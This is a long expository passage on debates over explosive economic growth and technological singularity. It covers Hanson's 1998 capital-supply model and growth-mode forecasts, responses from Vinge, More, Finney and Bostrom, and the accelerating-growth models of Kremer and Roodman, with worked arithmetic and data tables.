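Ten years later, in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), a review of *Radical Abundance*, Hanson returned to the question of how soon and how suddenly nanotechnology would arrive. He called Drexler one of his heroes and agreed that the laws of physics allow the machines Drexler described. But he argued that those laws are very little help in predicting how quickly people will learn to build them. Technology could advance at its present rate for a few more centuries before reaching the limits of nanotechnology, or ten times more slowly for millennia, and both would be consistent with the same physics.

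In the book, Drexler had written that the change could unfold "at Internet speeds". Hanson found no argument for this except that a mature form of the technology could do many things quickly. He replied that modern jets can fly around the world quickly, but this did not mean that the first country with any industry could conquer the world. Decades of slower progress separated early industry from the jet.

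Hanson guessed that engineers had covered 10 to 30% of the distance to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his figures give about 63 to 243 years, so the low end is sooner than the century he gave. Both ends are guesses, and Hanson asked experts for better estimates.

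Drexler's argument for suddenness applied to the last stage of development. He accepted that competitors usually reach a new technology years apart, but thought the leader could expand production so quickly that a normal lead would become a much greater advantage. This could be true even if the first assembler took another two centuries to build. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against the expectation that nanotechnology will arrive soon than against the claim that it could spread quickly once it arrives. One reader of Hanson's review commented that his estimate assumed human minds would do the work, and that advanced machine intelligence could reasonably be expected to speed it up.

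### Does getting smarter get harder?

In 1998 Hanson discussed Vinge's claim that intelligent machines would create more intelligent ones at an increasing pace. He described a simple version in which an engineer works on making itself 1% smarter. If the task always takes the same amount of thought, each improvement lets the engineer finish the next in about 1% less time. If the first improvement takes a week, the engineer would complete an infinite series of them in 101 weeks and become infinitely intelligent.

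Hanson objected that the engineer would make the easiest improvements first. If each one takes 1% more thought than the last, the greater difficulty cancels the greater intelligence and every improvement takes a week. Intelligence then grows exponentially, by about 68% a year. If each takes 2% more thought, the improvements come ever more slowly, and intelligence gains roughly the same fixed amount every week. A small difference in how fast the problems get harder therefore determines whether intelligence explodes or grows steadily.

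Hanson pointed to cases in which people had become better at learning or designing without setting off runaway improvement. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve with practice according to a power law. For example, if costs fall by a fifth each time a factory doubles the total number of units it has ever made, a factory with steady production might take one day to achieve the first reduction and 512 days to achieve the tenth.

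Hanson also cited the Flynn effect, the large rise in average intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, which had been steady but had not accelerated. Similarly, computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up. Hanson said that engineers became smarter while their design tasks became harder.

Chip design is the better test, because faster chips help people design the next generation of chips, while people who score higher on intelligence tests cannot use their extra ability to redesign their own brains. The examples show that improvement can help produce further improvement without accelerating. But people still did part of the chip design, so the examples do not show how strong the effect would be if machines did all the work.

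Hanson then considered how greater intelligence would affect the economy. He argued that if people or machines can calculate twice as fast, certain kinds of production become cheaper and world output rises, but only once. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger. But this would have been happening for thousands of years, so it was no reason to expect growth to accelerate faster than it had in the past.

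This argument treats thinking mainly as an input to production. Thinking is also an input to research, and faster researchers would speed up technological progress at least for a time. If ideas become harder to find, a single increase in thinking speed eventually leaves technology at a higher level but growing no faster than before, in research too. The result could be different if research repeatedly increased thinking speed, which is the feedback Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind.

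### More's "Surge"

Max More questioned Vinge's assumptions that superhuman intelligence would follow almost automatically once machines reached the human level, and that it would transform the world within hours, days or a few weeks. He thought the second assumption, which was the more economic one, was also the more doubtful.

Max More forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". He imagined a human-level mind that ran very fast, and argued that it would still have to wait for experiments and rely on slower minds. A few such minds would make little difference to the world, and even millions would produce what he called impressively swift improvements but no radical break. Superhuman minds would face similar limits, since they would need money and the cooperation of companies and people. They would gradually speed up the economy, but would mostly have to work at the pace of the larger and slower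 organisations around them.

More did not put a number on the surge. He expected growth to be faster than people were used to, but far too slow to look vertical on a graph. He thought that even if intelligence jumped suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. In the terms now used for growth, he was predicting a discontinuity in one technology without one in total output.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, writing that a "resistive term" can always stop a quantity from becoming infinite. Power failures, hostile neighbours and the need for physical supplies would hold back any group that tried to race ahead. Vinge did not expect infinite growth either, but he thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind.

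Vinge also answered the argument that organisations change slowly. Countries with large investments in old equipment had been reluctant to scrap it, but he expected new technology to become so superior and so easy to install that they would have little choice. This could shorten the delay considerably, but only if someone could produce the new equipment quickly and cheaply. More had made the same exception, saying that physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence. Both arguments therefore depended on the answer to the question Hanson and Clemmensen had debated two years earlier.

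### Computing power and growth

The open discussion on the list in September 1998 began with how processor speed relates to progress. In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave two reasons to doubt that the relation is simple. Progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become faster. Computer processors had also become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress.

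Hal Finney replied that many things affect progress, and that computing power might not yet have reached the threshold at which it would make much difference. This is possible, but it means that the absence of any effect up to 1998 could not count against Vinge's theory.

Finney used his comparison of total computing power with total brainpower to suggest how machines might cross that threshold. Hanson accepted nearly all of Finney's assumptions but replied that computing power would then double only about every two years. At that pace, machines that began with as much power as all human brains would take about 20 years to reach a thousand times that power and 60 years to reach a billion times.

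Finney had also suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas faster than society could use them. Hanson thought this was already normal, because there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice. He thought the rate at which society could absorb change had long limited growth.

Hanson believed that intelligence depends on a great many small insights. John Clark objected that even a billion insights might arrive quickly if machines discovered them at an astronomically higher rate. Hanson agreed that this would speed things up if everything else stayed the same, but he asked whether it would, and how much faster the insights would come. He said that Clark had not given a reason to expect an astronomical increase.

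By 16 September Hanson was losing patience. Vinge had reduced his position to two claims: that continued technical progress could plausibly create superhuman intelligence, and that later progress would be harder to understand than past progress. Neither claim is about speed, so Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his views on timing. Hanson conceded that he had been wrong to organise the discussion around Vinge's idea.

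The complaint was a little harsh, since Vinge had explained why he expected machines to speed up progress. But he had not shown how that reason led to an estimate of a month or two, let alone a day or two.

Two days later Hanson examined Yudkowsky's example of computers that design faster computers. He was unsure whether Yudkowsky meant that progress in hardware depends on the computing power of all humanity, including its machines, or only on the computing power used in hardware research. He thought the evidence fit neither version. World population had tripled since 1930, but hardware progress had not sped up to match. As far as he knew, it had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on hardware either. He did not think anyone would expect computers to improve twice as fast if the industry doubled its research staff the following year.

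Yudkowsky replied in the same collection that with feedback from machine intelligence, progress would no longer follow the human curve. He argued that positive feedback tends to push things to extremes, as in sexual selection among animals and competition between technical standards. But feedback can end well short of infinity, as it does in both of these examples. A peacock's tail stops growing when it becomes too great a burden on the bird, and a technical standard stops spreading once everyone has adopted it.

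Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, noted that the feedback had already partly begun. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted they could have designed current chips without the earlier ones. He expected computers to take over more of this work, but saw no reason why the result should be explosive rather than exponential. His example also weakens Clemmensen's contrast between assemblers and computers, because although the first computer may not have helped to build the second, later computers did help to build their successors, and progress in chips remained roughly exponential.

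### The silence of growth economists

Hardly any professional economists joined these arguments. In January 2000 the science fiction writer Damien Broderick asked the Extropians list whether anyone had published a professional analysis of the economic transition to nanotechnology. Robert Bradbury, another member, could think of only three people with enough breadth to begin one, one of whom was Hanson.

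Hanson (2000), in *RE: the economics of transition to nanotech*, replied that almost nobody studied the economics of future technology. Nearly everyone who took future technology seriously was a scientist or engineer, and many of them did not realise that social science could help. He thought someone with the equivalent of a doctorate in growth theory and a basic understanding of the technology could do the work without inventing much new economics. But the people with the economics training would not try. He wrote that they did not necessarily deny that such technologies would eventually appear, but broke into "giggle fits" at the idea of seriously studying them.

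This was one frustrated economist's impression of his colleagues. He exaggerated when he added that it had been hard to get them to study even computers, because economists had been working on general purpose technologies, with the computer as a leading example, since the early 1990s. But they had mostly studied inventions that already existed. Hanson published his own model of explosive growth in the *Journal of Transhumanism* in June 1998 and listed it among his non-academic publications.

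## Hanson's 1998 conditions for an economic singularity

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) worked out what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow much faster. He defined an economic singularity as growth in consumption per person far above 3% a year, his estimate of how quickly people discount the future. A single burst of extra output would not count, because he was looking for a change in the growth rate, but growth would not have to keep accelerating. Consumption per person had been doubling about every 35 years and computing power about every two, and many technology enthusiasts expected the economy's growth rate to catch up with that of computing power.

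### The supply of capital and the demand for it

To grow, an economy has to use some of its capital to make more capital. Hanson defined capital as anything that helps make products people want, so it includes a musician's skills as well as machines. An investment project is one way of using capital to make more, and its return is the rate at which it does so. If all the projects that current technology allows are ranked from best to worst, investors work down the list until the next project's return is too low. Technology therefore determines the demand for capital. The supply depends on how much people will save at a given return, which Hanson attributed to human nature.

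People want some reward for waiting. Hanson put it at about 3% a year, which halves the value of a future benefit about every 23 years. He based this on evolution. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources for a child one generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. People also benefit less from an extra dollar when they are richer, so if they expect their incomes to rise quickly, they will want a higher return on their savings.

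Hanson concluded that the supply curve is nearly flat over most of its length and then turns sharply upwards. On the flat part, a slightly higher return brings in much more saving. He estimated that between 1750 and 1995 the return rose only from 3% to 5%, while the share of that return that investors put back into new capital rose from 13% to 68%. The curve steepens as this share approaches 100%, because investors have little left to add.

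The economy therefore has two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and the return on investment hardly changes. In the fast mode, people already reinvest nearly everything, so better technology raises the return, and growth can become very rapid.

### Why the worst project matters most

Even in the slow mode, the best projects could return far more than 5% a year. Hanson argued that a technology that improved them further would not be enough to speed up growth, because investors race to be first and so use up the excess return. Hardly anyone owns a long-term right to carry out a particular project, such as colonising the moon or developing a new kind of car. Suppose a project would return 5% a year if someone began it now, but 15% if everyone waited ten years for the technology to improve. A company that waited would probably lose the project to a competitor,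 so somebody begins as soon as the project can earn the ordinary 5%.

Companies can also use up the excess by competing harder. In 1998 Microsoft's control of personal computer operating systems gave it a choice of very profitable projects. But while that position was still open, Microsoft and other companies had competed for it, and all of them had tried harder because they could foresee the profits.

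Hanson assumed that the average project returns about as much as the worst one funded. Under this assumption, an anticipated technology may greatly improve a moderate number of projects without affecting growth. To raise growth a lot, it has to create so many good projects that even the worst one still funded returns much more than before. Few technologies are that widely useful. Hanson pointed out that even if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay most of their present bills, which mainly cover delivery.

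Hanson's proviso that people see the technology coming matters for sudden breakthroughs, because rivals cannot compete for profits they do not expect. Whoever made a surprise discovery could therefore earn a very high return until others caught up. Hanson's argument is more convincing for technologies that investors can see coming for years, as they could with computers.

### The four equations

An appendix puts the argument into four equations:

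- Supply of capital: r = p + a g
- Demand for capital: v = v(s)
- Rental of capital: r = i v
- Accounting: g + n = s v

Here r is the return that investors receive, p is the 3% discount rate, g is growth in consumption per person and n is population growth. The letter a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and Hanson set it at 1. The total return on the worst project funded is v (he wrote it as A), and it depends on s, the fraction of the world's capital that people use to make more capital. Investors receive only a fraction i of the total return, because others can copy a new idea or otherwise benefit from it.

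The accounting equation can be rewritten as g = s v − n. Putting this into the supply equation gives r = p + a(s v − n). Since r is also equal to i v,

i v = p + a s v − a n

and therefore

v = (p − a n) / (i − a s)

For 1995, Hanson used population growth of 1.4% and assumed that investors receive half of the total return. With s at 0.34, v is 1.6% divided by 0.16, or 10%. Growth per person is then 0.34 × 10% − 1.4%, which is 2%, about the actual rate. (The last formula for g printed in the paper omits the subtraction of n, and so gives 3.4%, which is the growth of total consumption.)

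The denominator, i − a s, shrinks as s approaches 0.5, and small increases in saving then go with enormous increases in growth:

| Fraction of capital used to make more capital (s) | Total return on the worst project (v) | Return to investors (r) | Growth per person (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

The table shows the return people would demand before saving at each rate, not that a country could reach 77% growth just by saving more. Each extra percentage point of total return gives investors another half a point. But it also makes the economy grow faster, and people who expect to be richer want a higher return before they will save. When s is 0.34, this second effect offsets 0.34 of a point, leaving a net gain of 0.16. When s is 0.49, the net gain is only 0.01, so the total return must be sixteen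 times as high before people will save that much.

### The three conditions

Hanson derived three requirements for an economic singularity, assuming that a is 1:

1. Investment must on the whole benefit people other than the investors, so that i is below 1.
2. The saved fraction s must be very close to i.
3. The worst project that anyone funds must have a very high return.

A singularity requires investments to benefit people other than the investors, because the world cannot save more than its entire income. If investors received 110% of the total return because their projects harmed other people, growth per person would be only about 15% a year even if the world saved everything it earned. Population growth must also stay below 3%, about twice its 1995 rate, for the supply curve to keep its shape.

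Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, described the need to balance saving against the investors' share as fine-tuning, but s depends on the rest of the model. If better technology raises the return on the worst project, people save more, and s moves towards i without anyone aiming for it. At a total return of 160%, s is 0.49, and at 1,600% it would be 0.499.

The remaining hard requirement is the return on the worst project. The supply and rental equations give g = (i v − p)/a, so growth per person is half the amount by which the total return exceeds 3%. For world output to grow by 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, the worst project anyone funded would have to return about 63% a year, more than six times the 1995 figure. Every funded project would have to return at least that much, from the best new laboratory to the least promising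 shop or farm improvement.

Hanson thought that no technology so far had met these conditions, and that the world would probably take a long time to absorb even one as widely useful as the computer. He did not rule out a future exception, but he asked anyone who believed in one to explain, in standard economic terms, why it would meet the conditions.

### The extrapolation to 2150

Although he doubted that a single technology could bring on the fast mode, Hanson thought that all new technologies together might do it slowly. He used historical growth rates to estimate how far the world had already moved along the supply curve:

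| Year | Countries in the data | Growth per person | Population growth | Return to investors | Share of return reinvested (s/i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | more than 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

The reinvested share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1825 to 1995. At that pace it would rise the remaining 32 points in 160 years, which is close to Hanson's date of about 2150. If population growth stayed at 1.4%, growth per person would reach 5% around 2055, 13% around 2105 and 77% around 2145. This would be an enormous change, but people would have a century of rising growth as a warning.

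Nick Bostrom questioned the forecast in a commentary the journal published in July 1998. He pointed out that without the figure for 1750, which Hanson called very crude, the trend rested on three data points. He also suggested that people might have begun to save more because saving had become safer. In 1750 savers had more reason to fear that a monarch would seize their money or that a plague would strike before their savings paid off. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic". He said that he had included it mainly to show where the economy had been on his curve, and that he did not expect better data to keep supporting a straight line.

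A deeper problem is that nobody measured the reinvested share. Hanson calculated it from the growth rates, dividing total growth (g + n) by the return his supply equation implies (3% + g). As long as population growth is below 3%, this ratio can reach 100% only if growth per person is infinite, so drawing a straight line to 100% assumes a singularity. The line would also have put the share at about 74% by now. World output now grows by about 3% a year and population by a little under 1%, which gives a share of just under 60%. The share has instead fallen, mainly because population growth has slowed.

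### How much depends on the assumptions

Hanson admitted that he had chosen the value of i "somewhat arbitrarily" and that not knowing the true value was a cause for concern. The value determines whether a singularity is possible, since the model rules one out if i is above 1. It does not affect the date, because the reinvested share depends only on growth rates and preferences.

He also assumed that future investors would have much the same preferences as people today. The value of a matters more here than the discount rate. Economists often use a = 2 instead of a = 1, and a total return of 63% would then produce growth per person of about 14% a year instead of 29%. Hanson's evolutionary argument gives some reason to expect human preferences to stay the same, but it would not apply to machines that owned capital and decided for themselves how much to save.

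The equations also assume that the saved fraction changes slowly compared with consumption. They can compare an economy in the slow mode with one in the fast mode, but they cannot show what would happen if the world switched modes within a few months, as Vinge expected.

Dan Clemmensen had found another gap in the argument before the paper appeared. On 18 March 1998 Hanson posted a summary, *Why growth may stay slow* (Hanson 1998), to the Extropians list. Clemmensen objected the same day that better technology makes technologists more productive, so innovation could speed up even if the share of income invested in it stayed the same. Hanson conceded that if productivity could rise quickly while the return on investment stayed low, his argument did not imply slow productivity growth. Clemmensen then suggested that slow economic growth and explosive technical growth might happen together, because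 the newest products lose their value so quickly.

Billy Brown made a similar suggestion in the journal in 1999. He thought nanotechnology might eventually make cars for pennies while official output figures rose only modestly, so growth would be a poor guide to how well people lived. Hanson replied that a rapid fall in the price of most goods would certainly show up as rapid GDP growth, and that they were arguing about how fast prices would fall. Brown withdrew the objection.

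### Which technology could qualify?

Readers of the paper proposed a few candidates. Kathryn Aegis asked about digital currencies. Hanson thought they would be far from sufficient because regulation blocked most new markets, and better money would not change that. Bostrom proposed superintelligence combined with nanotechnology. Hanson agreed that both could have very wide uses, but was more sceptical that early breakthroughs in either field would lead quickly to advanced ones.

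The most promising candidate for causing a singularity is a machine that could do almost any job, because it would improve almost every project, including the worst. Such a machine is difficult to describe in the 1998 model, which treats machines, skills and knowledge as a single kind of capital and so does not distinguish a machine that helps a worker from one that replaces the worker.

Hanson soon became more willing to predict a singularity. In March 2000, he announced a revision of his 1998 paper on the eras of economic growth in a message to the same list (Hanson 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). The revision "basically" predicted a singularity within the next century, with the economy doubling in weeks. In a 2004 post to a successor of the list, Hal Finney asked how this fitted with Hanson's earlier conclusion that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy into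 very fast growth (Finney 2004, *Robin Hanson*).

The Hanson essay that Finney was passing on contains part of an answer. Since most of the world's income goes to human labour, Hanson thought that machines able to do nearly everything people do could have a far larger effect than cheaper land or energy. The machines could also multiply as fast as the economy needed them, whereas the number of human workers grows slowly. This is close to the explanation he had asked others for in 1998, but it does not show that such machines would arrive suddenly.

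## The view that growth jumps from one era to the next

Hanson doubted that a single invention would transform the economy, but he thought the growth rate of the whole economy had changed drastically at least twice. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into growth modes, long eras in which output doubles at a roughly steady pace. A shift to a new mode is a growth effect because it changes the rate at which output grows.

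He started from estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had assembled. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so early output is mostly a count of people multiplied by a bare living. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson swapped DeLong's population figures for newer ones that drew on genetic evidence. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum gives the results in round numbers:

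| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, but they nearly always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Hanson proposes that on rare occasions a fast-growing activity remakes the rest of the economy, which then grows at the new pace. Suppose a new kind of production starts at a millionth of total output and doubles every month while everything else stands still. After a year it is only 0.4% as large as the rest of the economy, but eight months later it is just as large. The new production would have almost no visible effect on national statistics until the last few months.

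Hanson suggested that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why faster growth did not begin earlier.

To describe the changeover, Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y in the formula (x^q + y^q)^(1/q). If q is 1, the two are simply added together. A larger q makes the switch sharper, and a q close to zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting q was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson explained the low second value by arguing that better farming freed workers for industry, while industry supplied farming with better tools.

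Oddly, the second result implies that industry alone doubles every 6.3 years in the fitted model, and that the economy was doubling only every 15 years because the changeover to industry was still under way. Industry does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

### The forecast and its arithmetic

If the next mode is faster than the present one by the same factor as before, the economy will grow 60 to 250 times as fast as it does now. Hanson wrote in 2008 that it would then double every week to a month. However, dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range fits better with the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks. The correction makes little practical difference, since an economy that doubles every three months still grows sixteenfold in a year.

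The date is much less certain. Farming and foraging each lasted seven to nine doublings, so by that standard the next mode was already overdue in 2008. Hanson got a date of about 2075 by using the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which went through 16 doublings. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, so the 2075 date depends on growth still speeding up. Counting the doublings slightly differently moved his estimates to between 2067 and 2120.

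The estimate of the new doubling time also depends on the model. Hanson's preferred model implied 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Another, which added four exponential curves together and fitted the data almost as well, allowed anything from 18 days to four years.

Hanson sketched how the change might look if it noticeably began in 2041 and was as gradual, relative to its own speed, as the Industrial Revolution. Growth that year would be only 6% higher than usual, or about 4.2% instead of 4%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

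Hanson became less confident in this view within a year. In the May 2000 version of the paper, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote in the abstract that the record "weakly suggests" one might appear.

### Why only labour is broad enough

The 2008 IEEE Spectrum article helps to answer Finney's question about how this forecast fits with Hanson's doubts about single inventions. Better parts usually improve a complex system only a little, and the world economy has more parts than any other human system. Hanson noted that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology had much effect on it. Fire, writing and computers all arrived within an era without changing its basic growth rate.

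Human time and attention are the exception, because nearly every kind of production needs them. Hanson pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on high ground and machines as a rising sea. For centuries the water rose slowly, and workers who lost one task usually gained because other tasks became more valuable. But if much of the remaining land is a plateau, a small further rise would flood most of it at once.

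He expected a plateau because he thought the first machines with human-level intelligence would probably be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. A copy of a person would be about as good as that person at most things. Current AI systems are not copies of brains, and their abilities are much more uneven. They may therefore take over tasks more gradually, so that growth would rise less abruptly even if it eventually reached the same rate.

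Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. First, machine workers can multiply faster than human ones, which he thought could double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Third, a growing economy would use more computers and put more effort into improving them.

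The first effect would only reduce a 15-year doubling time to between four and eight years. The second could do more. In his earlier paper Hanson put the doubling time of computer hardware at one to two years, and an economy that kept up with it would grow about 8 to 15 times as fast as it did in 2008. The third effect would have to be very strong to reduce the doubling time from there to weeks. The argument from labour gives a good reason to expect much faster growth, but the figure of 60 to 250 times comes from the historical pattern.

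### The case for smooth acceleration

The same record can also be interpreted without dividing it into eras. Fast modern growth could be a new mode or the result of continuous acceleration, according to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave the best-known economic explanation of how such acceleration could happen.

Michael Kremer's model starts from the fact that an idea takes the same resources to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, so technology progresses faster when there are more people.

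The second half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows until food runs short. In Kremer's equations, output is A × N^α, where A is technology, N is population and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. Better technology raises income, families grow, and the extra people bring income per person down to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, α is two-thirds, and a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

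Technology grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person and N is population. Population then grows at gN / (1 − α), so its growth rate is proportional to its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Growth still accelerates, though more slowly, if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. In that case, the growth rate rises roughly with the two-thirds power of population.

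Kremer's population figures allow a rough check. If the simple model were exactly right, the last column of this table would be constant:

| Date | Population (millions) | Yearly growth | Yearly growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
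| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of about seven while population rises by a factor of more than 35,000, which is impressive for such a simple model. Kremer also compared societies that had been cut off from one another and found that technology changed faster in those that started with larger populations.

### Why the doomsday formula failed

Von Foerster and colleagues published a formula in 1960 that describes nearly the same curve. Its doomsday date, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

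Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the forecast date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These tests all fall in the period when more people reliably led to faster population growth, so they could not show whether that would continue.

Population growth stopped accelerating within a few years of the article. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). Population stayed above the formula's curve until about 1993 because it had earlier grown faster than the formula predicted. The formula gives growth of about 1.5% for 1960, when the actual rate was 2%. For 1993 it gives 2.9%, but actual growth had by then been falling for 25 years.

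The reason was the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown because more children survived, and that families then chose to have fewer, especially as contraception and city life spread. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Von Foerster's group had urged governments to cut the birth rate by about half. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though mostly because parents wanted fewer children.

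Kremer's fuller model allows for this. Once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, incomes rise, and people with high incomes have fewer children. Better technology then no longer leads to more people, though more researchers would still improve technology. Growth could therefore accelerate again if the number of researchers could increase without more births, most obviously by having machines do research.

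### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to world output, rather than population, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He argued that this was more than curve-fitting, because ordinary growth models accelerate in the same way if people can invest in technology as they do in machines.

His example is an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it adds as much to each input as it produces, which doubles all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. If the economy then adds four units to each input, every input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. The next step multiplies output by 49. Solow's model avoids this acceleration because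 its technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy invests.

History is irregular, so Roodman added random shocks to his model that could represent plagues, wars or lucky inventions. He simulated history 10,000 times, starting in 10,000 BC. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, a very good fit.

The shocks did not remove the infinity, though Roodman had hoped they might. In simulations that began in 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never would was one in 10⁶⁹. That chance holds only if the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up, output exploded and then collapsed.

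He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. It was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and in 1913, even though the data used for those fits included the earlier growth. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century was a real break from the past, as Hanson's reading implies. Growth since 1990, however, has been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

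Hanson's preferred model also fits recent growth poorly. It implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but in Roodman's figures it only doubled. The simplest version, in which growth rose to a new level by about 1950 and has not risen since, fits recent decades best.

### What the ancient data can support

Both men relied on population estimates that nobody can check closely. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) examined six sets of long-run estimates and described the approach behind all of them as "educated guess-work". DeLong (1998) took his early population figures from such sources, so his output series has the same problem. The same few guesses therefore appear in several datasets that look independent.

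The answer can depend on which guesses about early population one uses. In Kremer's table, the population of foragers doubles about every 158,000 years after 300,000 BC and about every 22,000 years after 25,000 BC. On these figures, growth was speeding up long before farming, as the smooth reading requires. Hanson replaced these estimates with others that give a steady doubling time of 220,000 to 250,000 years. But he had only two new estimates, and he took a third from the older data to mark the end of the period. The geneticists who supplied the new ones said only that they could not rule out exponential growth.

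The farming era fits Hanson's account better. Kremer's figures show population doubling about every 870 years between 4000 BC and AD 1. Over the next fourteen centuries the doubling time rose to about 1,340 years, although there were many more people to have ideas. Plagues and invasions account for some of this slowdown, but the figures show no sign of steady acceleration across more than five thousand years.

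Hanson also reported that his models had an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of his models, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only three.

To test his method, Hanson fitted his models to data ending in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. But by 1900 the Industrial Revolution was more than a century old, so neither model had to predict the start of a new mode, which his forecast for this century requires.

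The small number of transitions is a more basic difficulty. If the next speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution as the last two, the chance that it falls between them, in the range of 60 to 250, is one in three. Adding the change from brain growth to foraging gives three draws and raises the chance of falling within their range to one in two, but the size of animal brains is not a measure of output. Both figures also assume that there will be another transition. The record supports a weaker conclusion, which Davidson calls the ignorance perspective. Growth has sped up greatly before for reasons that nobody fully understands, so it would be unwise to rule out another speed-up.

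### How abrupt was the Industrial Revolution?

Over a long enough timescale, the last transition, the Industrial Revolution, looks sudden. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, notes that living standards barely rose for thousands of years and then increased dramatically in less than two centuries.

The Industrial Revolution looks much more gradual in the British figures. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier estimated that British output grew by about 3% a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley lowered this to a little under 2%. Growth had been about 0.7% in the first half of the eighteenth century, so it took two or three generations to rise by little more than one percentage point. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were a small part of the economy, and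 most other industries changed slowly.

Farming also spread unevenly. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that while villagers at Abu Hureyra in Syria were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering. Foraging societies survived on several continents until quite recently.

None of this refutes the growth modes, because Hanson's own model makes the arrival of industry gradual. It implies that the growth rate takes about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to its new level, compared with about 2,400 years for farming.

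But the slow pace does affect what the two transitions imply about the next one. Hanson measured a transition's length in doubling times of the new economy. The transition to farming took fewer than three and the transition to industry almost 70. If the next economy doubles every 2.3 weeks, the transition to it would take between six weeks and three years. In calendar years, the two past transitions were closer in length, and a third as long as either would last for centuries.

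## The view that growth explodes once machines replace workers

Past speed-ups show that growth can rise sharply, but not what would make it rise again. Growth theory suggests one possible cause, which is machines that can do nearly all the work people do. An economy with such machines could enlarge its workforce by building more of them, and growth might become ten times faster or keep accelerating. This claim is about how fast output grows, and in most of the models behind it, technology improves smoothly and no single invention leaps above its past trend.

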